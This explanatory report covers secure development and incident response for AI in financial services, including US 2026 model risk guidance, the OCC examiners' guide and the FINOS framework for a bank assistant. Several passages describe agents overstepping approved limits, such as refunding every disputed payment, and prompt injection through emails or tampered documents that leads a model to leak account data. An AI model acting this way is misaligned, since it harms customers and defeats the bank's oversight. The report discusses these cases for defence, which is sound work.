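# Secure development and incident response for AI systems in financial services

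## How financial firms build and run AI, and what counts as an incident

Secure development of artificial intelligence (AI) in financial services means designing, building, testing and running AI systems so that they work as intended and are hard to misuse or tamper with. Incident response is what a firm does after an AI system has failed, leaked data or done something nobody approved. An AI system is a model together with the data, software, tools and people through which a firm uses it. The model is a program that uses patterns drawn from past data to turn an input into a score, a forecast or text. An AI agent is an AI system that also takes actions, such as moving money or changing a customer's record.

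### What firms use AI for

Lending is one of the older uses of AI in finance. A credit-scoring model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that they will not repay. Fraud models score card payments just before the bank approves them, and anti-money-laundering systems search transactions and raise alerts for staff to investigate. Trading firms use models to forecast prices and decide when to buy or sell. More recently, firms have added large language models, which generate text and code, to answer customers and help programmers write software.

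Of the 352 financial firms that answered the survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% had adopted AI to some degree and 52% were at least piloting agents. Three quarters were using or piloting AI in software development and almost as many in customer support, compared with 57% in fraud detection, 54% in credit risk and about two in five in trading. The firms described their own use of AI, participation was voluntary, and more than a third of the firms had 50 staff or fewer. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption in general, because the term has no clear definition.

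Firms also buy much of their AI from other companies. The Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms ran internal processes on outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Google train and sell access to. Whether a bank's AI system works properly therefore depends partly on work done at other companies.

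### A loan-scoring model from first idea to retirement

The AI development lifecycle is the sequence of stages from defining a use to switching the system off. A bank that wants a model to score personal loan applications first decides what the model should predict, such as whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on payments within a year. It also decides whether a person approves each loan before it goes ahead (a human in the loop) or only watches the results and can step in (a human on the loop). A poor definition at this stage is hard to fix later. For example, a model built to predict whether borrowers will fall behind in the first year will give good scores to borrowers who tend to fall behind in the second.

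The bank then gathers data on past loans. This data doesn't show whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so the model will be least reliable for people unlike the bank's earlier customers. Some fields can also cause problems. The number of calls from the collections department predicts default very well in old records but is always zero for a new applicant, and a postcode can act as a stand-in for ethnicity. Anyone able to alter the records can also alter the model built from them, which is one reason to track provenance, meaning where each dataset, model or piece of software came from and who has changed it.

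Building the model means fitting it to those records, usually with much code that the bank did not write. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines the AI supply chain to include everything from data labelling and software libraries to model weights (the numbers a model computes with), cloud providers and update channels. One compromised component can expose many otherwise independent firms at once.

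Testers next try the model on loans that were not used to build it. Loans from a later period are a harder test than a random sample from the same years, because a model can depend on conditions, such as low interest rates, that held throughout those years. Testers also compare error rates between groups of applicants and check how the model handles missing or absurd values.

At release, the bank connects the model to its application system and chooses a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns £600 and a default costs £6,000. If *p* is the chance of default, lending breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 600 = *p* × 6,000, or when *p* is about 9%. The bank refuses anyone above that. Suppose also that the developers built the model on monthly income, but the live system sends it annual income. Every applicant's income appears twelve times higher, so the estimated risks fall and the bank approves people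 it meant to refuse, even though no program crashes and each score looks normal.

Defaults take months to show, so a bank monitoring a lending model has to watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in approvals or a change in the incomes entered into the model. It also has to notice when economic conditions no longer match the data the model was trained on. For example, unemployment may rise, and borrowers given a 5% chance of default may start to default at a rate of 8%. About two thirds of the firms in the Cambridge survey did not check their AI for bias. Retiring a model also carries risk, because another department may still be using its scores, and the bank may need the model and its records to explain a refusal that a customer disputes.

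A customer-service assistant or a coding agent goes through the same stages but has more parts that can go wrong, including the instructions in its prompt, the documents it looks up and the tools it may use. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for a release in which the operator limits a system's authority, its connections and the damage it could do. The operator gives the system narrow permissions, requires human approval for risky steps and keeps the ability to roll back the model, code or settings to an earlier version.

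### Who checks the model

Banks have long treated wrong model outputs as a source of loss in their own right, and they manage this risk through a practice called model risk management. Each bank keeps a list of its models, with an owner and an approved purpose for each. People other than the developers test each model before release, and the bank monitors it afterwards and tests it again when it changes materially. US regulators issued new guidance on the practice in 2026.

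Developers and the business unit that wants an AI model build it and are accountable for its daily performance. Independent risk staff, often called the second line, challenge the design and test results and can hold back a release. Internal auditors check whether both groups followed the bank's rules, and supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, examine the whole arrangement. In the UK, the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

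Independent checking takes time. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), on meetings held in late 2025, reports that cautious second-line staff and traditional validation methods slow AI releases. Some of the delay arises because those methods are poorly suited to newer systems. A validator can backtest a loan model by running it on old applications and comparing its predictions with what happened. But *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports a consensus among researchers on financial AI that backtesting is insufficient for generative agents, because their output varies from run to run.

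Regulators and financial firms disagree about who is responsible for bought-in models. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators would place responsibility primarily on the financial firm. Only 18% of firms agreed, and their most common answer was to decide case by case. Under the established regulatory standard, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* notes, accountability and liability rest with the firm, so a bank has to answer for decisions made with a supplier's model even if it cannot inspect that model.

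### How AI incidents differ from other computer incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system fails, exposes data or acts outside its approved limits, whether or not anyone attacked it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions and finds that they differ on whether to include events that nearly cause harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes them, while the definitions of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the EU's AI Act require harm to have occurred. If the bank in the loan example caught its income error before paying out any money, the error could count as an incident under the first definition but not under the other two. The wider definition is better for a firm's own purposes because the same error may get through next time.

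Much of ordinary computer security assumes an intruder or a breakdown, but in the loan example nobody broke in and every machine kept running. A faulty AI system's output can also look plausible enough that the people meant to catch the error pass it on. Thapa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises electricity grid operators. Someone tampers with a document the assistant uses, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. A bank employee reading an AI summary of a customer's file is in much the same position.

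Finding the fault is also harder. Language models commonly choose their words with some randomness, so a question that got a wrong answer can get a right one when an investigator repeats it. The cause may lie in the data, the prompt, the model, or permissions that give the system unnecessary access. It may also be a prompt injection, in which someone places text in the model's input, for example in an email that the system reads, and the model follows it instead of the instructions of its operator or user.

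Most incidents take one of three forms.

A system fails when it gives wrong results or stops working. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man he could fly first and claim the airline's bereavement fare later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the company to pay him about C$812, as Popchanovska and colleagues recount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument a bank might also try.

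A system leaks data when it exposes information to people who should not have it. In 2023 a breach of ChatGPT exposed users' conversations and payment information, and Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted the service. Leaks also start when staff paste customer records into AI tools their employer has not approved, a practice known as shadow AI.

A system acts unexpectedly when it does something outside its approved limits, even if every component works. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, describes agents that take an unforeseen step toward their assigned goal. Such a step can open a vulnerability that is hard to spot at the time, and the problem can grow while the agent keeps working inside the bank. For instance, an agent told to clear a backlog of disputed payments might refund them all. Cao (2026), in *Before giving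 AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks should decide in advance how much to delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene.

One event can be more than one type of incident. For example, a prompt injection that makes an agent email account details to a stranger is both an unexpected action and a leak.

### The phases of response

Incident response has six phases:

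- Prepare: decide who may stop the system, and rehearse.
- Detect: notice that something is wrong, through monitors, staff or customers.
- Contain: limit the harm before anyone knows the cause, if necessary with a kill switch, a tested means of halting the system or removing its power to act.
- Recover: repair the system or roll it back, test it and return it to service.
- Report: inform the authorities, customers and partners who need to know.
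- Learn: establish the causes and change whatever allowed them.

While the system is off, the firm needs a fallback, a manual or simpler process that keeps the service running. In the loan example, staff might assess applications by hand. The phases overlap because the firm may have to report the incident long before the repair is complete.

### What the research finds missing

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that incident detection at Microsoft was weaker for generative AI services than for other services. People rather than automated monitors noticed 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in the others. False alarms were about three times as common as in other services, and mitigation took roughly 1.7 times as long. Many incidents passed between teams before reaching the right one. The same root cause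 could require different types of fix, which limits how far a firm can script repairs in advance. The data come from one cloud provider and provide little direct evidence about banks, although many banks rent services of this sort.

Sidhu and colleagues find no standard way to rank AI incidents by severity and no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, which mature high-risk industries track routinely. They also stress that investigators need extensive records from before an incident, including what users asked, what an agent did, how its permissions changed and who approved which safeguards. Existing memory systems for agents may not preserve enough of this, and fuller logs of customer conversations create a privacy risk.

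*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice in containing AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Existing procedures suit data leaks fairly well, but mostly do not suit model tampering, model theft, manipulated inputs or systems that pursue the wrong aims. Controls are also split between the firm that uses a model and its supplier, since a bank can disable its own application but only the supplier can retrain the model or withdraw a faulty version for everyone. The paper therefore calls for written procedures for each role, clear authority to take disruptive steps, and exercises. The experts consulted for the paper ranked such procedures third for cost-effectiveness among possible security measures, but not in the top ten for importance. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or monitoring, an interest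 that is more relevant to the paper's calls for testing and audits than to this recommendation.

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what organisations do after an AI incident. They took 9,705 entries, covering all industries, from three public incident databases, with one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses described in each article and found at least one in about 70% of the articles. It then labelled 6,893 entries with up to five of 32 response types each. The researchers took 23 of these types from an existing list, compiled from published safety frameworks, and added nine that they saw in the news, including court action, compensation and denial.

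Investigation of the incident was the most common of the 32 types, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Court action and regulatory action are separate types, and 34% to 45% of entries included at least one of them. Only 20% to 25% mentioned that anyone had restricted the system or switched it off, and 3% to 4% recorded a denial or a refusal to act.

To check the sorting, two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers. The researchers measured agreement between any two labellers as the number of labels they shared divided by the number of distinct labels either had used. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. The model was about as consistent as a human reader, though human readers often disagree on this task. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, 87% were faithful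 to the article.

The larger weakness is that news reports cover lawsuits and fines but not a bank that quietly rolls back a model, so the low figure for restrictions does not show that firms seldom switch systems off. Some of the responses were only announcements, and the study did not check whether anyone carried them out. It also did not establish which responses reduce harm or prevent a repeat, so a firm writing its own procedures cannot yet learn this from the public record.

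## United States, 2026: the Treasury-backed control framework and the examiners' guide

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the guidance on model risk management that had applied since 2011. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Two other documents from 2026 partly fill the gap. In February, the financial industry published a voluntary framework of controls with US Treasury backing, and in November, the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a guide for its bank examiners.

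### The April guidance on models

The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC sent it to banks as Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance covers building, using, validating and monitoring models, and deciding who is responsible for them. Validation includes checking whether a model's design and data suit its purpose, known as conceptual soundness, and comparing its predictions with actual results. The guidance also covers validating models that a bank buys from suppliers.

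The regulators expect the text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual business. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on the models banks use to detect money laundering.

The regulators also narrowed the definition of a model. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the 2011 definition covered any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates. The 2026 definition covers only complex methods and drops mathematical theories from the list. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a program that blocks every transfer above $10,000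 is not a model.

The regulators say they left out generative AI and agents because both are new and changing fast. The guidance covers a loan-scoring model but not the chatbot that explains a refusal to the applicant. An agent that uses the scoring model and then pays out the loan is only partly covered. The regulators planned to ask banks and others for information about AI before going further. The law firm Davis Polk expects the regulators to set out principles for these systems in later guidance (*Key changes under the federal banking agencies' revised model risk management guidance*, 2026).

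About half of the firms in the Cambridge survey were at least piloting agents, so banks were already using the excluded systems. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that procurement, legal, audit, compliance and other departments must update their assumptions for machines that act without being asked. It proposes testing whether a bank can name, without making a phone call, the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes. Many firms would probably name a committee, but stopping a payment run at night requires a specific person who can be reached.

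### The Treasury-backed framework

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework comes from the Cyber Risk Institute, a not-for-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. More than 100 organisations took part, from credit unions to multinational banks and insurers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that writes technical standards, also played a large part. The framework adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from 2023 for organisations of every kind. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes the financial services version in detail. KPMG helped write that version and sells services for adopting it, so its account is better evidence of how the framework is organised than of how well it works.

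A firm begins by answering a questionnaire about its use of AI, which covers business impact, governance, deployment, third-party AI, goals and data sensitivity. The answers place the firm in one of four stages of AI adoption.

| Stage | Use in the business | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | No AI in critical functions or business decisions | Older systems, no models developed in-house |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks only | Isolated applications that face no customers and handle no sensitive data |
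| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes, but not critical decisions | Wider use and more data, still no in-house models |
| Embedded | AI acts on its own in critical functions | Sensitive data or in-house models, at full scale across the firm |

A firm's stage determines how many control objectives apply to it. A control objective is a result that the firm should achieve, such as knowing which laws apply to its AI. The firm chooses the controls. Firms at the Initial stage have 21 objectives, and firms at the Embedded stage have all 230.

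The stages do not fit every firm. A small bank that buys a chatbot for its customers has already passed the Minimal stage, because the public uses the chatbot. A small lender with one scoring model of its own does not match the Evolving description, which excludes in-house models, but its AI is not spread across the whole firm either. The lender has to judge which stage fits best, and its choice could add many objectives to its workload.

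A single stage for the whole firm can also hide differences between its systems. Suppose a bank uses AI only to summarise meetings, and then one department connects an agent to the payment system. The bank's overall use of AI has barely changed, but the worst possible error has become much more expensive. The bank should answer the questionnaire again before the agent goes live.

The Cyber Risk Institute arranged the 230 objectives under NIST's four functions. Govern (policies and responsibilities) has 81 objectives, Map (the purpose and setting of each system) has 47, Measure (testing and evaluation) has 59, and Manage (acting on risks and incidents) has 43. Each function is divided into categories and sub-categories, and most sub-categories contain three to five objectives.

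Objective GV-1.1.1, for example, belongs to the Govern function, in the category on policies and processes and the sub-category on legal compliance. To meet it, a firm "identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations, and sector requirements" into its rules for AI. When requirements change, the firm must update those rules and check that it still complies. A bank could show a list of the laws that apply to each AI system, with the name of the person who tracks each law and the date of the last review.

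NIST's sub-categories set the topics for the rest, and several concern secure development and incidents. The table restates five of these topics, with examples of evidence that a bank with a customer-service assistant might keep.

| NIST topic | What the firm should be able to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection (Map 2.3) | Explain why the data are suitable and representative | A record of where the assistant's documents came from and who approved them |
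| Security and resilience (Measure 2.7) | Evaluate both and document the results | Results of prompt injection tests, with the date of each repair |
| Incident practices (Govern 4.3) | Test AI, identify incidents and share information about them | A written procedure and notes from a rehearsal |
| Deactivation (Manage 2.4) | Override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use | A log of the last shutdown test, with the time it took |
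| Incident tracking (Manage 4.3) | Track errors, respond, recover and tell those affected | One register for the whole firm that includes near misses |

A single register matters because staff in different departments see different parts of the same fault. The call centre may hear that the assistant quotes an old interest rate, while the technology team sees a failed document update. If each department keeps its own list, nobody may connect the two. Sidhu and colleagues found that no near-miss tracking system for AI is in wide use, so a firm that wants to learn from near misses has to build its own record.

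The framework's reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, a total of 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence. In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises auditors to pay close attention to the guide, which it says runs to more than 400 pages. KPMG cautions that the examples do not guarantee that a firm will satisfy a regulator or auditor, and advises firms to weigh the value of each piece of evidence against the cost of producing it.

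Auditors who use the reference guide learn more from test results and system logs than from policies, because some evidence shows only that a document exists. In the loan example, the live system sent annual income to a model built on monthly income. The bank could have had an approved data policy, a named data owner and a signed release form, but none of these would have revealed the error. A test that compared incomes in the live system with those in the training data would have found it within minutes.

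The framework also dates quickly. Its references include the 2011 model risk guidance, which the regulators replaced two months after the framework came out.

### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC issued its guide, *Super Intelligence*, as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026. An executive order of autumn 2026 introduced the term Super Intelligence, or SI, for the technologies US law previously called artificial intelligence. In the guide, the term therefore includes ordinary chatbots and simple agents, and does not mean a machine more capable than people.

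The guide covers AI in everyday banking, such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC considers it most applicable to generative AI and agents, the two areas the April guidance omits, and leaves other AI models to that guidance. Under the guide, examiners assess AI within existing risk categories. For example, a chatbot that gives customers unlawful advice is a compliance problem, and an agent that sends a payment twice is an operational one.

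The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, appear under more than one pillar.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
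| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank handles a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
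| Assurance | How the bank knows its controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge |

#### Risk tiers

The OCC suggests sorting AI uses into risk tiers by what could go wrong, how much decision-making the bank has handed to the system and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication does not set the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

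*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the factors a bank may consider, including whether the bank can reverse an error, how it affects customers and finances, what the system has permission to do and which other systems depend on it.

| Factor | Simple agent that starts payments | Advanced model that drafts internal memos |
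|---|---|---|
| Effect of an error | Money goes to the wrong account | A colleague reads a false statement |
| Reversibility | Poor once the recipient has withdrawn the money | Good until someone relies on the memo |
| Autonomy | Acts without waiting for a person | Produces text for a person to use |
| Permissions | Can instruct the payment system | Can read selected documents |
| Relative tier | Higher | Lower |

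Either system's tier can change if the bank changes what the system is allowed to do. If the bank lets the drafting model read customer files and send emails, a prompt injection could make it leak data, so the model belongs in a higher tier. If the payment agent can only move up to $50 between a customer's own accounts, an error costs little and the bank can reverse it, so the agent belongs in a lower tier. Restricting what an agent may do is often cheaper than assigning more people to monitor it.

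This approach also covers systems that the April guidance leaves out. Software that follows fixed rules generally isn't a model under that guidance, however much money it can move. A bank that relied on its list of models to find its riskiest AI could therefore miss the payment agent.

Consequences can be hard to judge in advance, however. One wrong memo does little harm, but a drafting model that repeats the same mistake in 3,000 credit files could distort lending decisions for months. A bank should therefore assess the harm if the same error occurs every time, as well as the harm from a single error.

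#### Secure development

Under the purpose component, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may record before release, and again after any material change, what a system should and should not do. The record may also state who can start the system, which data and other systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. For example, a refund agent might be allowed to read disputed card payments and refund up to $200, but not to change a customer's address. Developers can then turn each limit into a software permission, and testers can try to make the agent exceed it.

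The cybersecurity component covers secure development, access rights, data and model integrity, incident response, and recovery. The OCC suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in or cause harm. For example, permission to change addresses is a risk even if the agent has never used it, because an attacker could exploit it through prompt injection. The OCC leaves the choice of technical controls to the bank.

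Governance may include approval at key lifecycle stages and a complete inventory of AI uses. The OCC also extends data governance to data generated while a system runs, including prompts, outputs and logs. A customer-service assistant's conversation logs can accumulate a large amount of personal information, even if the developers removed personal details from the data used to build it.

#### Resilience

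For uses with greater consequences or autonomy, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, keep the service running and recover. These steps closely match the phases of incident response, with a kill switch for suspension and a fallback for continuity. Testing them together matters because each may depend on another. For example, a bank might be able to stop its refund agent in a minute but have no one available who knows how to process refunds manually.

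The same component includes outside agents that customers send to the bank's website or app. The bank did not build these agents and cannot switch them off, so it can do little more than limit or block their access.

Examiners may also look at monitoring. The OCC distinguishes average performance from rare events that could cause material harm. An agent that handles 99.9% of 10,000 refunds correctly still makes ten errors, and one of them might be a refund of $1 million. An immediate alert on large refunds would catch that error, which would not be visible in a monthly accuracy figure.

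#### Human oversight

The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop, and a person on the loop needs the authority and practical ability to intervene. A manager who only receives a report the next morning did not supervise the night's payments and could not have stopped them. How much human involvement a bank needs may depend on the system's autonomy and on the consequences, reversibility and volume of its work.

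The OCC used AI to help prepare the guide and states that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content. This is an example of a human in the loop at low volume, with only one document to review and plenty of time to read it.

### Guidance without legal force

None of the three documents binds a bank. The OCC told banks that failure to follow the April guidance would not lead to supervisory criticism. The Treasury-backed framework is voluntary (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). The OCC does not expect banks to use its November guide to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

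Banks have reason to be wary of such assurances because, according to Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. This can happen when a bank that wants an uneventful examination prepares answers to the examiners' questions. Its auditors and consultants then build checklists from the guidance, and after a few years staff may no longer remember that the checklist was optional.

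According to the copy on the website CustomsMobile, an OCC regulation bars examiners from issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that management must address, merely because a bank departed from guidance. It also bars the OCC from taking enforcement action on that basis. Examiners may still cite guidance, including in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct. Under the April guidance, regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

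Suppose an examiner finds that nobody at a bank can stop its payment agent outside office hours. The examiner can explain that a fault on a Friday night could drain money until Monday, and can point to the suspension arrangements in Bulletin 2026-54 as one way to prevent this, but cannot criticise the bank for failing to follow the bulletin. The examiner therefore has to show a danger at this particular bank, not just a difference from the bulletin, and the bank can answer that it has another safeguard, such as a low daily limit on payments.

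Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. By contrast, before the OCC's guide appeared, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued that examiners already had some tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely.

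The documents will probably influence what banks prepare, because examiners will base questions on them. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the OCC guide indicates what examiners may consider, even though it creates no requirements. But a bank with a good reason for doing something differently is in a stronger position than under the 2011 guidance. Outsiders will find it hard to check how examiners behave, since US examination reports are confidential.

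The OCC's guide also covers only part of the banking system. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though the OCC supervises many of the largest, which have national charters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. Two banks that use the same AI agent may therefore face different questions from examiners.

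### Human approval and inattentive reviewers

Nearly every plan for controlling AI includes human approval, which is attractive because it leaves a clear record of who agreed to what. Research in other fields suggests that human approval often fails when errors are rare or when the reviewer sees the machine's answer first.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

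Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings, presented as coming from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

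Neither experiment involved bank staff, and checking a refund differs from reading a scan. Still, a reviewer approving an agent's work faces both difficulties, because most proposals are correct and the reviewer sees each one before forming an opinion.

Suppose a refund agent proposes 1,200 refunds a day and four reviewers each work seven hours without breaks. Each reviewer has 84 seconds per refund. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, there are 12 errors a day. Reviewers who miss 7% of the errors let through about four wrong refunds in a five-day week, and those who miss 30% let through 18, although the bank's records show that a person approved every one.

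If reviewers reject almost nothing, the agent may be very accurate or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A bank can find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong refund proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. The bank must make sure that the test refunds cannot reach the payment system.

It can also ask reviewers to judge at least a sample of cases before they see the agent's answer. This takes longer, so it best suits large or irreversible decisions. For small refunds, automatic limits on the amount and number of payments may protect customers better than a tired reviewer, because software applies the limits consistently.

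Human approval is a reasonable main control for decisions that are few, important and slow, such as a large business loan. For thousands of quick decisions, it needs support from limits and regular tests of the reviewers. The OCC mentions volume and a practical ability to intervene, which gives examiners grounds to ask about this. The most useful record to request is how often reviewers catch known errors.

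### Singapore's guidelines

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on draft AI risk management guidelines addressed directly to all financial institutions, including insurers and fund managers. The draft covers older models, generative AI and agents in one text, whereas US bank regulators have split them between documents. Firms would list their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, while the OCC sets technical sophistication aside. They would have twelve months to adapt after MAS issues the final version. KPMG lists the MAS guidelines among the references for the US industry framework. MAS guidelines carry no penalties of their own, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's overall risk. A firm in Singapore therefore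 has a more direct reason to follow the text than a US bank has to follow the OCC's guide for examiners.

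## The FINOS framework: securing code, data and model in a bank's AI assistant

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), part of the Linux Foundation, is an industry body in which banks and technology companies write software and standards together and publish them for anyone to use. Its AI Governance Framework is a free catalogue of the risks of generative AI in finance, with controls for each. The catalogue gives the developers of a single system more detail on how to achieve the results that the Treasury-backed framework lists for a whole firm.

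### Authors and contents

FINOS (2024) released a first draft of the framework in October 2024. The framework became its own open-source project in May 2025 (Eberhardt, 2025, *New Project Announcement*). Version 1 followed a month later with 34 risks and mitigations. Eberhardt (2025), in *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, credits that version to a sub-group of the foundation's AI readiness special interest group.

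FINOS says it had more than 100 members in 2026. An executive of the Canadian bank BMO sits on its governing board. Its members also include suppliers such as Protect AI, an AI security company that joined in 2024. The framework's list of filtering tools includes Protect AI's LLM Guard, which is free, but a bank should still compare it with other tools.

FINOS (2025) released version 2 in November 2025, adding risks specific to agents and bringing the total to 46 entries. FINOS (2026) published version 3, which contains 24 risks and 25 mitigations, on 26 October 2026. Judging by their catalogue numbers, the three new entries are the risk of malicious add-ons for AI coding tools, a control for that risk, and a detailed design for human approval of an agent's actions.

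FINOS classifies 11 risks as operational, 10 as security and three as regulatory. Seventeen mitigations prevent problems and eight detect them. Most entries describe how to put a control in place and what makes it difficult, but include little measurement of how well the controls work.

### An assistant that can open disputes

Suppose a bank adds an assistant to its app. A customer can ask why a card payment of £38 appears twice, and the assistant answers from that customer's statements and letters. If the payment looks wrong, it can also open a dispute. Each question goes through five steps:

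1. The customer logs in and types a question.
2. Software searches the customer's documents for relevant passages.
3. The software combines the bank's instructions, the question and the passages into one prompt and sends it to a model that the bank rents from a supplier.
4. The model returns an answer or a request to open a dispute.
5. A separate program, which FINOS calls a tool manager, checks the request and passes it to the disputes system.

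Developers call steps 2 and 3 retrieval-augmented generation. The technique makes invented answers less common but does not eliminate them.

### Customer data

A statement contains far more than the assistant needs to explain a £38 payment. Everything in the prompt leaves the bank, and the supplier may store it. The simplest protection is to send only the data each question requires. For most questions, that is the date, amount and merchant of a few payments, and none requires the customer's date of birth.

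If the model has to tell two accounts apart, software can replace their numbers with "account A" and "account B" and keep the key that matches labels to numbers in a separate system at the bank. FINOS calls this tokenisation. The software puts the last four digits back before the customer sees the answer. Masking also replaces a detail with a stand-in but keeps no key, so it suits data that nobody will need to restore, such as the names in old complaint letters.

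Developers should remove unnecessary details from documents before indexing them for search, because a stolen index could expose customers almost as badly as stolen bank statements. To search by meaning, software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar passages close together. People can't read an embedding, but FINOS cites research showing that much of the original text can be recovered from it.

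To test this, developers can create 1,000 fictitious customers, ask the assistant typical questions about them and search everything sent to the supplier for their account numbers. The bank can also leave a few fictitious records in the live system and watch for them elsewhere, because finding one on a public website would reveal a leak. The supplier's contract should forbid training on the bank's data and limit how long the supplier keeps it. These measures don't protect a bank statement if an employee pastes it into an unapproved chatbot.

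FINOS recommends a test environment that closely matches the live one but contains synthetic or cleaned data. Copying live accounts is the easiest way to give developers realistic data, but more people can usually get into a test system and fewer people monitor it. The test environment also needs its own passwords and keys, or a developer trying out the dispute tool could open real disputes by mistake. Testers can check the separation by trying to open a live dispute from the test system and confirming that the attempt fails.

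### Retrieval that follows access rights

The index holds documents for every customer, but the search must return only those that the logged-in person may see. Ordinary software has to enforce this rule before the model receives anything. FINOS strongly discourages relying on an instruction in the prompt never to reveal other people's data, because attackers can easily get a model to disregard it.

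That software takes the customer's identity from the login session, never from the conversation, so typing in someone else's customer number has no effect. Every passage in the index has a tag recording who may read it, and the software searches only passages with a matching tag.

The software needs to remove other customers' passages before it searches. Suppose the bank has two million customers with similar statements, and the search returns the five passages closest to the question. If the software searched first, all five would usually belong to other customers, and removing them would leave the assistant with no passages to answer from.

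Access rights also change. If the bank updates the tags only at midnight, a former partner removed from a joint account at 9 a.m. can still get answers about it from the assistant for another 15 hours. Checking the rights in the original system for every question closes this gap but slows each answer. Even correct tags may be too coarse, since a letter about a joint mortgage can discuss both borrowers' incomes.

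Testers can put an invented word in one fictitious customer's statement, log in as another customer, and try everything they can think of to make the assistant produce it. They should also remove someone from a joint account and time how long that person's access lasts.

### Prompt injection

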